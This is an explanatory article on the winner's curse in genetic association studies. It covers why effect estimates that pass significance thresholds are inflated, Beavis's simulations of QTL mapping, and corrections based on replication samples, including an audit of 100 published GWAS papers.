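# Winner's curse corrections for effect sizes in genetic association studies

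## How a genetic scan picks its results, and why the picked estimates are too large

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the genome for places where differences between people go along with differences in a trait, such as height or the risk of a disease. Researchers test thousands to millions of places and report the few with the strongest statistical evidence. The reported effects are on average larger than the true ones, because a place is more likely to be reported if the study happened to overestimate its effect. Geneticists call this overestimation the winner's curse. It arises when researchers use the same data to choose a result and to measure it. Statisticians have devised a range of corrections for it since the early 2000s.

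The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. Thaler (1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who wrote about bidding for drilling rights in 1971. Each company estimates the value of a tract with some error, and the winner tends to be a company that guessed too high. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bidding science saved*, their article was also the first to use the phrase. In quantitative trait locus (QTL) mapping, the search for regions of the genome that influence a measurable trait, the same problem is called the Beavis effect, after Beavis, whose simulations exposed it.

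### What a scan measures

Most scans test variants called single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are positions in the genome where people differ by a single letter. Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter at that position. For a trait like height, researchers fit a straight line of the trait against the number of copies, and the slope is the variant's estimated effect size. For a disease, they fit a logistic regression, and the effect size is the change in log odds per copy. Papers often convert this to an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect.

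Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of people to the next. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-statistic, and a z far from zero is evidence that the variant is associated with the trait. With a million variants, the ordinary 5% significance level would let through about 50,000 by chance alone. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to adjust the cut-off for about a million independent tests. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives the genome-wide threshold, a p-value below 5 in 100 million, or an absolute z above about 5.45. A study's power for a given variant is the probability that the variant passes this threshold.

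Variants that lie close together tend to pass from parent to child together, and the resulting correlation is called linkage disequilibrium. Because of it, a variant can be significant without affecting the trait, so long as it lies near one that does. A single variant that affects the trait can also make many of its neighbours significant, sometimes hundreds. Researchers then usually report only the variant with the smallest p-value in the region. *Best (but oft-forgotten) practices*, a review of methods that use variants to study cause and effect, lists this selection as a source of overestimation.

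Other scientists mostly see a scan's summary statistics, which list the estimated effects and their standard errors. Privacy rules make the individual genetic data hard to obtain, as *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) notes, so many corrections use only the summary statistics.

### The expected size of a result that passed

The standard model of the bias needs only one assumption. Write μ for the true effect divided by its standard error. In a large sample the z-statistic then follows a normal distribution centred on μ with a standard deviation of 1:

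z ~ N(μ, 1)

The model treats the standard error as known, which does little harm. Zhong and Prentice found in 2008 that selection distorts the standard error far less than it distorts the estimate.

Suppose a study reports the variant only if z exceeds a threshold c. (Real scans also accept large negative values, but these contribute almost nothing when μ is well above zero.) Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The probability of passing, or power, is 1 − Φ(c − μ). Among the results that pass, z has the density φ(z − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ)) for z > c, which is a normal curve with the part below c removed and the rest scaled up to have an area of one.

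To get the mean of this truncated curve, substitute u = z − μ and integrate (u + μ)φ(u) from c − μ upwards. The part with u integrates to φ(c − μ), because the derivative of φ(u) is −uφ(u). The part with μ integrates to μ times the power. Dividing both by the power gives

E[z | z > c] = μ + φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

The fraction on the right is the bias, in units of the standard error. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner's Curse in Genetic Studies*, derive the same expression and note that the average selected estimate exceeds the true effect unless the power is 100%.

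With c = 5.45, the formula gives the values below. The last column shows the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the selected z and μ.

| True μ | Power | Expected z after selection | Inflation | MSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.78 | 93% | 7.8 |
| 4 | 7% | 5.90 | 47% | 3.7 |
| 5.45 | 50% | 6.25 | 15% | 1.0 |
| 6.5 | 85% | 6.77 | 4% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 99.5% | 8.02 | 0.2% | 0.96 |

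An unbiased regression estimate can be biased within a subset of samples chosen by looking at the results. Suppose a thousand teams run the same scan, each on its own sample, and consider one variant with μ = 4. Its thousand z-statistics average 4. In about 74 of the samples the variant passes the threshold, and those 74 z-statistics average 5.9. The other 926 average about 3.85, and no team announces them as discoveries. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, explain that the estimate is unbiased before the data come in, but not once attention goes only to significant results.

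Selection can also reduce the coverage of confidence intervals. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is 50% or less, the 95% interval for a result significant at the 5% level contains the true value less than 95% of the time. Coverage can be much lower at the genome-wide threshold. The usual 95% interval around a selected estimate covers the true value about 66% of the time for μ = 4 and never for μ = 3, because any z that passes the threshold is then more than 1.96 standard errors above the true value.

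### Power decides how bad it is

The bias term and the power both depend on c and μ only through their difference, so the bias in standard errors depends only on power. It is about 1.9 standard errors at 7% power, 0.8 at 50%, and close to zero near 100%. As a percentage of the true effect, the bias also depends on the threshold. Xu and colleagues quote a figure of roughly 60% inflation at 10% power from a 2009 review by Ioannidis, Thomas and Daly. At that power, the formula gives about 42% with c = 5.45 and close to 60% with a looser cut-off of around one in 100,000.

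Earlier researchers had shown the link with power mostly by simulation. Van Zwet and Cator gave what they describe as the first formal proof, for the two-sided case. The relative inflation depends on the effect and its standard error only through their ratio, falls as that ratio grows, and rises with the threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more false positives, but it also increases the inflation for any given true effect that passes. With μ = 4, loosening the cut-off from 5 in 100 million to 5 in 10,000 would reduce the inflation from 47% to about 12%. It would also admit many variants with no effect, whose estimates are pure error.

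Increasing the sample size works better. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample doubles μ. For a variant at μ = 4, this raises μ to 8 and reduces the expected inflation from nearly 50% to 0.2%.

Simulated scans show the same pattern across whole genomes. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, generated scans of a million variants each under eight combinations of sample size, heritability (the share of the trait's variation that genes account for) and polygenicity (the proportion of variants with any effect). They counted a significant variant as badly overestimated if its estimate exceeded the true effect by more than 1.96 standard errors. The share of badly overestimated variants fell when they raised the sample from 30,000 to 300,000 people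 or heritability from 0.3 to 0.8. It rose when they spread the effects over 1% of variants instead of 0.1%, since each variant's effect is then smaller. All three changes affect power, which Forde and colleagues consider probably the best single summary of how severe the winner's curse is.

Real data agree. Jiang, Gill, Butterworth and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse*, took body mass index data from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and split them at random into three equal parts, 100 times over. One part each time played the role of the discovery sample, the data in which researchers find an association. For variants that passed the genome-wide threshold in at least one round, the estimates from the rounds in which they passed were up to five times their average over all rounds. For variants whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or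 lower, the inflation stayed under 25%. (That is the smallest of a hundred p-values, so in a typical round the evidence for these variants was weaker.)

*The projack*, a paper on resampling corrections, illustrates this with a psoriasis scan. The original researchers tested 480,000 variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 controls, then measured ten of the most significant ones again in a replication sample of 5,000 patients and 5,000 controls. All ten replication odds ratios were closer to 1 than the naive (uncorrected) estimates from the discovery sample. The largest odds ratio, 2.78, shrank comparatively little, as expected for a strong effect that the first study had good power to detect.

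The bias can make replication studies too small. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a team that plans around an estimate that is 47% too large will recruit less than half the people it needs. It may then fail to replicate the association and wrongly conclude that the original finding was false.

### Passing a threshold and coming out on top

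So far the overestimation has come from a threshold. Dudbridge and Newcombe, whose 2019 account Forde and colleagues report, call this selection bias and distinguish it from ranking bias, which comes from sorting many variants and looking at those near the top. (Geneticists also use "selection bias" for distortions that depend on who takes part in a study, which is the sense in *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) and a separate problem.)

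Ranking and significance thresholds can each bias estimates without the other. Suppose a scan tests a million independent variants with no effect, and we pick the one with the largest z. On average that z will be about 4.9, which is below the genome-wide threshold. The estimate is still wrong by almost five standard errors, because we picked the largest of a million. A researcher who tests one variant and publishes only if it is significant produces selection bias with no ranking. An ordinary GWAS has both kinds of selection, since researchers apply a threshold and then give the most attention to the top of the list.

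The truncated-normal formula for selection bias uses one variant's μ and the threshold, but nothing about the other variants. Ranking bias depends on how many other variants there are and how their true effects are spread. Forde and colleagues conclude that a method that adjusts each variant separately can address only selection bias, and that ranking bias calls for a method that considers all the effects jointly.

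### What it costs to remove the bias

The formula for the bias can be inverted to correct an estimate by finding the μ whose expected selected z equals the observed z. This removes much of the bias but multiplies the noise about fivefold. In the table, the expected selected z rises only from 5.78 to 6.25 as μ goes from 3 to 5.45. A difference of half a standard error in the observed z, which is well within chance, therefore moves the corrected estimate by about two and a half standard errors.

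Xu and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Zöllner and Pritchard, who used corrected effects to estimate how many people a replication study would need. The right answer was 1,261, but the estimates ran from about 500 to about 100,000, a range too wide to be much use in planning a study.

Xu and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of an effect exists once the result has been selected for significance, even when the variance is known. Such an estimator would have to subtract an amount from z that averages out to exactly the bias term for every possible μ. After multiplying through by the power, this condition requires the subtraction, weighted by a normal curve centred on μ and integrated over all z above c, to equal the height of that curve at c. Only an infinitely narrow spike at z = c satisfies this for every μ, and such a spike leaves every z above the threshold uncorrected.

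Statisticians judge corrections mainly by mean squared error (MSE), which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Forde and colleagues use its square root, root mean squared error (RMSE), in their simulations because it is on the same scale as the effects. They warn that ranking methods by bias alone could favour those with highly variable estimates.

An estimate from a fresh sample of the same size has no selection bias, and its mean squared error (MSE) is exactly 1 in squared standard errors. The naive estimate, taken from the scan that selected it, has a much larger MSE at low power, the same MSE at 50% power, and a slightly smaller one above 50%, where the threshold mainly removes estimates that chance made far too low. A correction can therefore improve the estimate a lot at low power but only a little at high power, where subtracting too much can move it further from the truth.

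Shrinkage is the alternative to correcting each result in isolation. It moves estimates toward a central value, usually zero, by an amount that depends on their noise. Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage is needed to reduce bias in results chosen because they were large, whereas textbooks tend to present it as a way to reduce variance by accepting some bias. They add that the reduction in bias relies on a correct description of how the true effects are distributed.

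## Beavis's simulated crosses and overestimated effects in QTL mapping

Plant and animal breeders encountered the winner's curse before human geneticists had genome-wide scans. In QTL mapping, they search for loci in families they have bred, often of only one or two hundred individuals. At that sample size, the power to detect most loci is low, and the effect estimates that pass the significance threshold can be many times too large.

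### How a cross locates a QTL

A typical experiment starts with two inbred lines that differ in a trait, such as a tall and a short line of maize. Plants within an inbred line are genetically identical, so the first-generation offspring (F1) of the two lines are also identical, with one chromosome of each pair from each line. Breeders then cross F1 plants with each other to produce an F2 generation, or cross them back to one of the original lines. When an F1 plant makes pollen or egg cells, its paired chromosomes exchange large pieces, so every F2 plant inherits a different combination of segments from the two original genomes.

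At any position, about a quarter of the F2 plants carry two copies from the tall line, half carry one and a quarter carry none. Researchers genotype the plants at markers spaced along the chromosomes and compare the average heights of the three groups at each marker. A difference too large to attribute to chance suggests a QTL near the marker.

Geneticists usually report the size of a QTL as the share of the trait's variance that it explains. Suppose each copy of the allele from the tall line adds a to the height. The number of copies in an F2 plant has a variance of 1/2, so the locus contributes a²/2 to the variance of height, and dividing by the total variance gives the share. A locus that explains 5% of the variance adds about 0.32 standard deviations per copy. Because the share depends on the square of a, a threefold overestimate of a means a roughly ninefold overestimate of the share.

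Detecting loci with small effects requires large crosses. According to the textbook chapter *Linkage Mapping And Characterizing QTLs* (2022), a single test at the 5% level needs about 100 F2 progeny for 90% power to detect a locus that explains 10% of the variance, and about 1,050 for one that explains 1%. A genome-wide search needs more progeny because its significance threshold is stricter.

### Beavis's simulations

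Breeders who repeated a field experiment often found different QTL the second time. Broman, Churchill and colleagues (2003) list three possible reasons in *Sample Size, Power & Thresholds*: the environment, genetic differences between the crosses, and chance. William Beavis, a plant geneticist, isolated the role of chance in simulations he published in 1994 and 1998. In one set-up, he gave ten QTL the same effect and let only chance differ between trials, and repeated trials still detected different QTL.

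The estimated effects were also too large. In another set-up, with 100 F2 progeny and 40 QTL that each explained 1.6% of the variance, Beavis detected only 4% of the QTL. Those detected appeared to explain an average of 16.3% of the variance each, about ten times the true value. At 4% power, an experiment detects 1.6 QTL on average, so a breeder would typically report one or two of the 40 QTL, and each would seem to explain about a sixth of the variance. If detections are independent, two such experiments detect any of the same QTL only about one time in sixteen.

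Beavis's work is usually summarized as showing that the variance explained by QTL was greatly overestimated with 100 progeny, slightly overestimated with 500, and estimated close to the truth with 1,000. This summary doesn't hold for QTL with very small effects. A QTL that explained 0.75% of the variance had a 3% chance of detection with 100 progeny, and its average estimate when detected was 15.8%, about 21 times the true value. With 1,000 progeny, the chance of detection was still only 25%, and the average estimate was 1.5%, twice the true value.

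At 100 progeny the two averages, 16.3% and 15.8%, are almost equal, although one kind of locus was twice the size of the other. The threshold accounts for most of this. QTL researchers measure evidence by the LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the data with a QTL at that position and without one. In an ordinary regression, the estimated share of variance follows from the LOD score and the number of progeny n:

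variance explained = 1 − 10^(−2 × LOD / n)

With the common LOD threshold of 3, any QTL detected in a cross of 100 progeny has an estimated effect of at least 13% of the phenotypic variance, whatever its true effect. The minimum is 2.7% with 500 progeny and 1.4% with 1,000. An estimate just above the minimum therefore provides very little information about the true effect.

### Two biases in the same number

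Shizhong Xu worked out the theory of this bias in 2003. He treated the estimated effects of detected QTL as draws from a normal distribution cut off at the detection threshold. Göring and colleagues had done the same in 2001, when they argued for estimating effects in independent samples. This approach leads to the truncated-normal formula of the previous section, which gives a bias of 1.75 standard errors at 10% power and 2.67 at 1%.

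Estimates of variance explained are also biased upward even without a significance threshold. Wang, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Estimating genetic variance contributed by a quantitative trait locus*, trace this bias to squaring the estimated effect. The errors in an unbiased estimate cancel on average, but not after the estimate is squared. Its expected square is the true squared effect plus the squared standard error, so even a locus with no effect gets a positive estimated variance.

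The two biases can be written in one formula. Let μ and c be as before, and write h for the bias term of the truncated-normal formula. Squaring z and averaging over the truncated curve gives

E[z² | z > c] = μ² + 1 + (c + μ)h

The 1 comes from squaring and is present even without selection, while the last term comes from the threshold. A locus that explains 1% of the variance in a cross of 400 has μ of about 2, and a LOD threshold of 3 corresponds to c of about 3.7. After selection, the expected z² is 17 instead of 4, and 12 of the 13 extra units come from the threshold. In a cross of 3,600, μ is 6 and the expected z² is 37.3 instead of 36, with most of that small bias coming from squaring.

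Squaring an estimated effect overstates the variance due to a locus on average, so Wang and Xu's group subtract the squared standard error from the squared estimate. In data on 278 rice hybrids, one locus had an estimated effect on grain weight of 0.528 with a standard error of 0.112. The correction lowered the estimated variance due to this locus from 0.279 to 0.266, and its share of the total variance from 6.7% to 6.4%. For the strongest locus for body weight in 110 F2 mice, the share fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. In simulated samples of 25 to 250 individuals, the corrected estimate was unbiased at every sample size, while the bias of the uncorrected estimate had almost disappeared at 250. Wang and colleagues conclude that the correction matters only in samples of fewer than about 200 individuals.

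Subtracting 1 from z² also does little for a QTL that has passed a strict threshold. A LOD score of 3 corresponds to a z² of 13.8, so with that threshold the subtraction lowers the estimated variance by about 7% at most. Correcting a tenfold inflation, like the one in Beavis's simulations, requires a method that accounts for the threshold.

In 2021, Xu's laboratory published a correction for overestimated effects in linear mixed models, which many QTL and GWAS researchers now use. Related plants resemble each other because they share many small genetic effects, and a mixed model accounts for this with a random term that is more strongly correlated between closer relatives. The test statistic is essentially z² and follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of the square of a normal variable with a nonzero mean. The correction truncates this distribution at the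 significance threshold, then finds the true effect size for which the average statistic above the threshold equals the observed one.

They applied the method to grain width in 524 rice varieties with more than 300,000 SNPs and found two significant loci. The estimate for the locus on chromosome 5 stayed at 12% of the variance because its test statistic was far above the threshold. The estimate for the locus on chromosome 9 fell from 9% to 6%. The true values are unknown, so the evidence that the method works comes from the team's simulations. A second paper, *Estimating genetic variance contributed by a quantitative trait locus* (Xu, 2024), extended the correction to loci with more than one kind of effect, such as dominance, where one copy of an allele has more or less than half the effect of two.

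### Simulated QTL in two panels of fruit flies

Xu's 2003 equation agreed with Beavis's simulations of crosses between two lines. Many geneticists have since adopted panels with more varied ancestry, and King and Long (2017) measured the bias in two of them in *The Beavis Effect in Next-Generation Mapping Panels in Drosophila melanogaster*. The first panel consists of inbred fruit fly lines descended from wild females caught in Raleigh, North Carolina. King and Long used 185 of these lines and tested about 2.4 million SNPs one at a time. The second panel had 878 usable lines, bred from eight founders whose descendants interbred for 50 generations. In this panel, they tested at about 11,000 positions whether the trait depended on which founder a line's DNA came from.

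In each simulation they placed one QTL at a random location, made it explain 5%, 10% or 20% of the variance, and added random noise to produce trait values. They set the significance threshold so that 5% of scans of a trait with no QTL would give at least one false positive. They ran 1,000 simulations for most combinations of panel, sample size and effect size, and up to 6,000 for those with very low power.

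They also tested replication by generating new trait values for the QTL they had detected, with the same true effect and the same number of lines, and mapping the QTL again. The second search covered only the region around the QTL, so it could use a looser threshold. The table gives the results for a single SNP that explains 5% of the variance. The inflation factors are rounded and apply approximately to both panels; the other two columns are for the eight-founder panel.

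| Lines | Inflation of variance explained | Power of the first scan | Detected QTL found again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6 times | 1.3% | 16% |
| 185 | 3 times | 6.9% | 17% |
| 500 | 1.5 times | 48% | 90% |
| 878 | 1.1 times | 93% | 99% |

All the QTL in the last column are real. Nothing about them changed between the two scans except the random noise, yet with 185 lines more than four in five failed to reappear. (The 16% for 100 lines rests on just 25 detected QTL, so it is a rough figure.)

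The inflated estimate makes a failure to replicate look surprising. A researcher who detects the locus explaining 5% of the variance with 185 lines will estimate that it explains around 15%. At this sample size, QTL that truly explained 10% of the variance replicated 73% of the time, and those that explained 20% replicated 97% of the time. The researcher would therefore expect a repeat to succeed, although its actual chance is about one in six.

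Replication was even harder in the wild-derived panel, where the larger number of tests requires a stricter threshold. With all 185 lines, King and Long detected a 5% QTL in 1.6% of simulations, and only 2 of the 49 detected QTL replicated. For a 10% QTL, the power was 15% and the replication rate was 31%.

Detecting the same QTL in both panels is harder still because only 34% of the SNPs vary in both. Of the 49 QTL detected in the wild-derived panel, 27 also existed in the eight-founder panel, where King and Long detected 6 with 185 lines and 17 with 878. They also had to assume that the rest of the genome would not change the share of variance a locus explains, which is unlikely to hold exactly for real traits.

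The effects of even large loci can be overestimated in very small samples. In simulations of the Collaborative Cross, a panel of mouse strains, *Determinants of QTL Mapping Power in the Realized Collaborative Cross* reports threefold inflation with 40 strains and twofold inflation with 72 for a QTL that explained 20% of the variance.

### Major genes and false contradictions

Small studies gave biologists the impression that a few genes of large effect control most traits. A typical study reported a handful of QTL, one or two with very large effects and the rest with modest ones. According to *Linkage Mapping And Characterizing QTLs*, researchers usually took this pattern to reflect the true distribution of effects. Beavis's simulations produced the same pattern from loci with equal effects. Linkage adds to the impression, because the large pieces of chromosome in a cross can carry several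 small-effect loci that together look like one large-effect locus. Finer mapping often splits such a QTL into smaller ones.

The bias matters for theories of evolution because biologists have used mapped genes to judge whether adaptation proceeds by large genetic changes or many small ones. *Identifying the genes underlying quantitative traits* describes Rockman's argument that mapping methods favour variants of large effect and then overestimate their effects. In Rockman's view, the variants biologists have found are a biased sample and a poor guide to how adaptation usually works.

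Low power also made studies that agreed with each other look contradictory. King and Long argue that when one team finds a QTL and another does not, the failed replication is no evidence that the gene acts only in some genetic backgrounds unless something else supports that conclusion, because many real QTL are more likely to fail to replicate than to succeed. They advise researchers to state the smallest share of variance that their sample could have detected, so that readers can see how close an estimate is to that minimum.

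Some researchers now check their own results by simulation. *Genetic dissection of assortative mating behavior* reports three QTL for mate preference in a cross of 139 butterflies, which seemed to explain between 23% and 31% of the difference between males of the two parent species. The team simulated loci with a range of effect sizes and checked which would have produced significant estimates as large as theirs. By a strict criterion, two of the three QTL explained at least 10% and 20% of the difference, and the team concluded that the bias was not great. This conclusion depends on which true effect sizes are plausible to begin with. If almost all loci for mate preference had small effects, the same estimates would be more likely to come from small effects that were overestimated by chance.

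Larger crosses can detect loci with smaller effects directly. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (Cromie, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured the growth of 9,344 yeast strains descended from eight founders and found between 19 and 49 QTL in each of ten growth conditions. *Barcoded bulk QTL mapping reveals highly polygenic and epistatic architecture* (Nguyen Ba, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) also found that yeast traits depend on many loci, and it found interactions between them. Low power can make interactions appear where there are none, but real interactions can still exist.

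## Re-estimating effects in new samples: an audit of 100 published studies

In 2001, Göring, Terwilliger and Blangero examined statistical corrections for effect estimates from genome scans and found them unsatisfactory. According to Forde and colleagues, the three held that geneticists could measure a locus's effect accurately only in a sample independent of the one in which they had found it. Replication in a second sample is now a routine part of a GWAS. It gives an unbiased estimate as long as researchers keep the second sample separate from the first and both come from similar populations.

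### Why a fresh sample removes the bias

Write X for the discovery estimate of an effect β, and Y for the replication estimate. Each equals β plus a random error, and the two errors are independent because different people took part. Selection favours variants with a large error in X, but this has no bearing on the error in Y, so the average of Y is still β:

E[Y | X passed] = β

The equation holds for any threshold or ranking rule and any distribution of true effects, so researchers don't need to model how they selected the variant. But they have to report Y whatever its value. If they publish only the variants that are significant again in the second sample, they also select on Y, and the bias returns.

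A team without a second sample can hold back part of its own data, for example by searching one half and estimating effects in the other. Halving the sample divides μ by √2, so a variant with μ = 6.5 in the full sample has μ = 4.6 in the half used for discovery. Its chance of passing the genome-wide threshold drops from 85% to 20%. The estimate from the other half is unbiased but has twice the variance of an estimate from the full sample. *Selecting predictive biomarkers from genomic data* shows a similar loss in a simulated search for genetic markers that predict how patients respond to a treatment. Power fell from around 90% with all the data to between 35% and 45% after splitting.

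Splitting the sample improves estimates mainly for the variants it is least likely to detect. At μ = 4, the estimate from the held-back half has a mean squared error of 2, in squared standard errors of the full sample, compared with 3.7 for the naive estimate. But such a variant would be detected only 0.4% of the time in the other half, compared with 7% in the full sample.

Recruiting new people avoids this loss of power. Xu, Craiu and Sun list the usual objections: it takes time and money, and the new sample may differ from the old one in its population or in how researchers recruited it.

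### Pooling brings part of the bias back

Many teams that have a replication sample publish only a weighted average of the discovery and replication estimates, because combining the data gives more power to detect associations. Palmer and Pe'er agree that pooling increases power but point out that it also produces more false positives and biased effect sizes.

The usual weights are inversely proportional to the squared standard errors, which in practice means roughly in proportion to sample size. If discovery has weight w, then

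pooled estimate = wX + (1 − w)Y

and, since Y is unbiased, the bias of the pooled estimate is w times the bias of X. With two samples of equal size, half the winner's curse remains. If the replication sample is a quarter of the size of the discovery sample, four-fifths remains.

A simulation by MRCIEU, an epidemiology unit at the University of Bristol, illustrates the case where the discovery and replication samples are the same size. It used a million variants, 1% of them with a real effect, and 50,000 people in each sample. In the discovery sample, 33 variants passed the genome-wide threshold. Among those with positive estimates, the discovery estimates were too high by 0.0127 on average, a little under two standard errors. The pooled estimates were too high by 0.0061 on average, and the replication estimates were almost exactly right on average.

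In this simulation the pooled estimates were also less accurate than the replication estimates, even though they drew on twice as many people. Their root mean squared error was 0.0087, against 0.0071 for replication alone. This doesn't happen in every study. With equal samples, the error of the pooled estimate is the average of two independent errors, so in squared standard errors its MSE is

(MSE of the naive estimate + 1) / 4

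Replication alone has an MSE of 1, so pooling is more accurate whenever the naive estimate has an MSE below 3. At the genome-wide threshold, this happens when power is above about 12%. Most of the real effects in the simulation were far too small to reach that power. A researcher who wants the smallest error for a well-powered variant has a good reason to pool, but the pooled estimate will still be too large on average.

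### An unbiased estimate from both samples

No unbiased estimator exists for a selected result if the only data available are those used to select it. With a replication sample, unbiased estimation becomes possible, and Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, built an estimator that combines both samples. They adapted a method from clinical trials in which researchers test several treatments, take the most promising ones to a second stage, and then estimate how well those work.

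Bowden and Dudbridge's estimator starts from the replication estimate, which is unbiased but doesn't use the discovery data. Many other pairs of discovery and replication results would have given the same pooled estimate and left the variant in the same place in the ranking. The estimator averages the replication estimate over all those pairs. Averaging keeps the estimate unbiased and, by the Rao-Blackwell theorem, cannot increase its variance. The average doesn't depend on the unknown true effect, so researchers can compute it from summary statistics.

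The formula is simplest when the two samples are the same size. Let p be the pooled estimate in standard errors of a single sample, that is, the average of the two z-statistics. Let L and U be the discovery z-statistics of the variants ranked just below and just above. For the top variant U is infinite, and for the lowest-ranked one L is the significance threshold. Then

estimate = p − (1/√2) × [φ(l) − φ(u)] / [Φ(u) − Φ(l)]

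where l = √2(L − p) and u = √2(U − p). (The full version allows for unequal samples and for effects in either direction.)

The top variant in MRCIEU's simulation had a z of 7.26 in discovery and 5.45 in replication, so the pooled estimate, p, is 6.36. The second-ranked variant had almost the same discovery z, so L, the value the top variant had to exceed, is also 7.26. The formula subtracts 1.24 from p and gives 5.12. Among variants with this pooled estimate and a discovery z above 7.26, the average z would be 7.60 in discovery and 5.12 in replication.

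Bowden and Dudbridge applied the estimator to two scans by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a British project. In 2007 the consortium published scans of seven diseases, each comparing about 2,000 patients with the same 3,000 controls. Other teams had followed up ten variants for type 1 diabetes, in 4,000 patients and 5,000 controls, and eleven for Crohn's disease, in 1,182 patients and 2,024 controls. The table gives odds ratios for six of the variants.

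| Disease | Variant | Discovery | Replication | Pooled | Bowden and Dudbridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | rs17696736 | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Diabetes | rs2292239 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Diabetes | rs12061474 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Crohn's | rs17234657 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Crohn's | rs9292777 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Crohn's | rs10801047 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

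The third diabetes variant shows how pooling can mislead. The replication study found no effect, yet the pooled odds ratio is 1.10. Oddly, the corrected odds ratio for the second Crohn's variant is higher than both of the estimates used to calculate it. This variant ranked second in the scan, not far below the first and well above the third. Selection on that rank therefore excluded more overestimates than underestimates, so the correction raises the odds ratio.

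For most variants the corrected estimate is very close to the replication estimate. In the diabetes data the two sets of log odds ratios have a correlation of 0.99. This is largely because the corrected estimate has to be unbiased given the ranking. If the variants ranked just above and below a variant have similar z-statistics to it, its rank confines its discovery estimate to a narrow range, and the exact value adds little information. When the range is very narrow, the formula returns the replication estimate.

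Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016), in *Accounting for selection and correlation in the analysis of two-stage genome-wide association*, compared confidence intervals for the two highest-ranked Crohn's variants. For rs9292777, the estimator's 95% confidence interval was 12% narrower than the interval from replication alone. For rs17234657, the two intervals were almost identical, and both were much wider than the pooled interval. Because the two variants lie in the same region, they also extended the estimator to variants in linkage disequilibrium. A strong positive correlation between the two would have raised the estimated odds ratio for rs17234657 from 1.16 to as much as 1.32. The correlation in European reference data was −0.28, which hardly changes the estimate.

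Bowden and Dudbridge's estimator has the smallest variance of any that is unbiased given the ranking, but a biased estimator can have a smaller mean squared error (MSE). When they simulated scans that always detected the same associated variants, their estimator always had a lower MSE than replication alone. The advantage grew when the replication sample was small compared with the scan, but then the pooled estimate could be even more accurate. When they added 300,000 variants with no effect, the pooled estimate did worse than both their estimator and replication alone. Zhong and Prentice's pooled estimate, which is corrected for the significance threshold, had the lowest MSE in most cases but was still somewhat too high for the top variants.

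Bowden and Dudbridge still prefer the unbiased estimate. GWAS samples are so large that the estimate's error is small in absolute terms, and true effects are so small that even a modest bias could change which associations researchers pursue. That argument is weaker for someone who needs the most accurate number, for instance to predict a patient's risk.

### Counting replications across a field

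If the winner's curse explains why associations fail to replicate, corrected discovery estimates should predict how many will replicate. Palmer and Pe'er tested this using the GWAS Catalog, a public database of published associations. They collected all 332 of its papers on quantitative traits that included a replication attempt and appeared in journals relevant to human genetics.

Most of the papers were unusable. Palmer and Pe'er needed the effect, standard error, allele frequency and sample size for both stages, for every variant that the team had tried to replicate, and they needed the p-value threshold that had selected those variants. At least 58% of the papers left out information that a reader would need to check their claims of replication. (Palmer had contributed to 12 of the 332. Ten of those failed the filters, seven because of incomplete replication data.)

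The remaining 100 papers listed 2,691 variants, many of which were close together and reflected the same signal. Palmer and Pe'er kept only variants at least a million letters of DNA apart, which left 1,652 independent loci. Where a paper reported several variants at a locus, they picked one at random, because picking the strongest would have added another layer of selection.

For each locus, they then calculated the replication study's power to reach a p-value below 0.05, given its sample size and the estimated effect. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of replications. They did this once with the raw discovery estimates and once with estimates corrected by Zhong and Prentice's method, which adjusts each estimate for the threshold it had to pass.

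| Replication standard | Predicted from raw estimates | Predicted from corrected estimates | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p below 0.05 | 1,498 | 888 | 793 |
| p below 0.05 divided by the number of loci in the paper | 1,235 | 610 | 519 |

Based on the published effects, 91% of the loci should have replicated at the looser standard, but only 48% did. The winner's curse accounts for 610 of the 705 missing replications, so most of the failures are what one would expect from real effects that were smaller than the published ones.

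The other 95 are too many to attribute to chance. Palmer and Pe'er traced them to two features of the papers. Thirteen papers reported variants discovered in people from one continent and tested for replication in people from another. Forty-eight of the remaining 87 papers gave a single replication sample size for all their variants.

A single sample size reported for a whole study is usually too high. Large studies combine data from many cohorts, and some cohorts may lack data on a given variant, so the sample size varies between estimates. Suppose a paper reports 20,000 people, but only 10,000 of them had data on a particular variant. An expected z-statistic of 3 with the full sample would fall to 2.1 with half of it. Power calculated from the reported sample size would be 85%, but the real power would be about 56%.

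That left 39 papers, with 707 loci, that used the same continental ancestry in both stages and gave a sample size for each locus. For these loci, the corrected estimates predicted 458 replications, and Palmer and Pe'er counted 457. At the stricter standard, the estimates predicted 316 and Palmer and Pe'er counted 304, a difference well within chance. Predictions from the raw estimates were still very inaccurate.

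The two counts matched to within one locus partly by luck, since chance alone would usually put them several loci apart. Errors can also cancel out and leave a correct total. But the corrected estimates were better at predicting which loci would replicate, scoring 0.785 against 0.582 for the raw estimates on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

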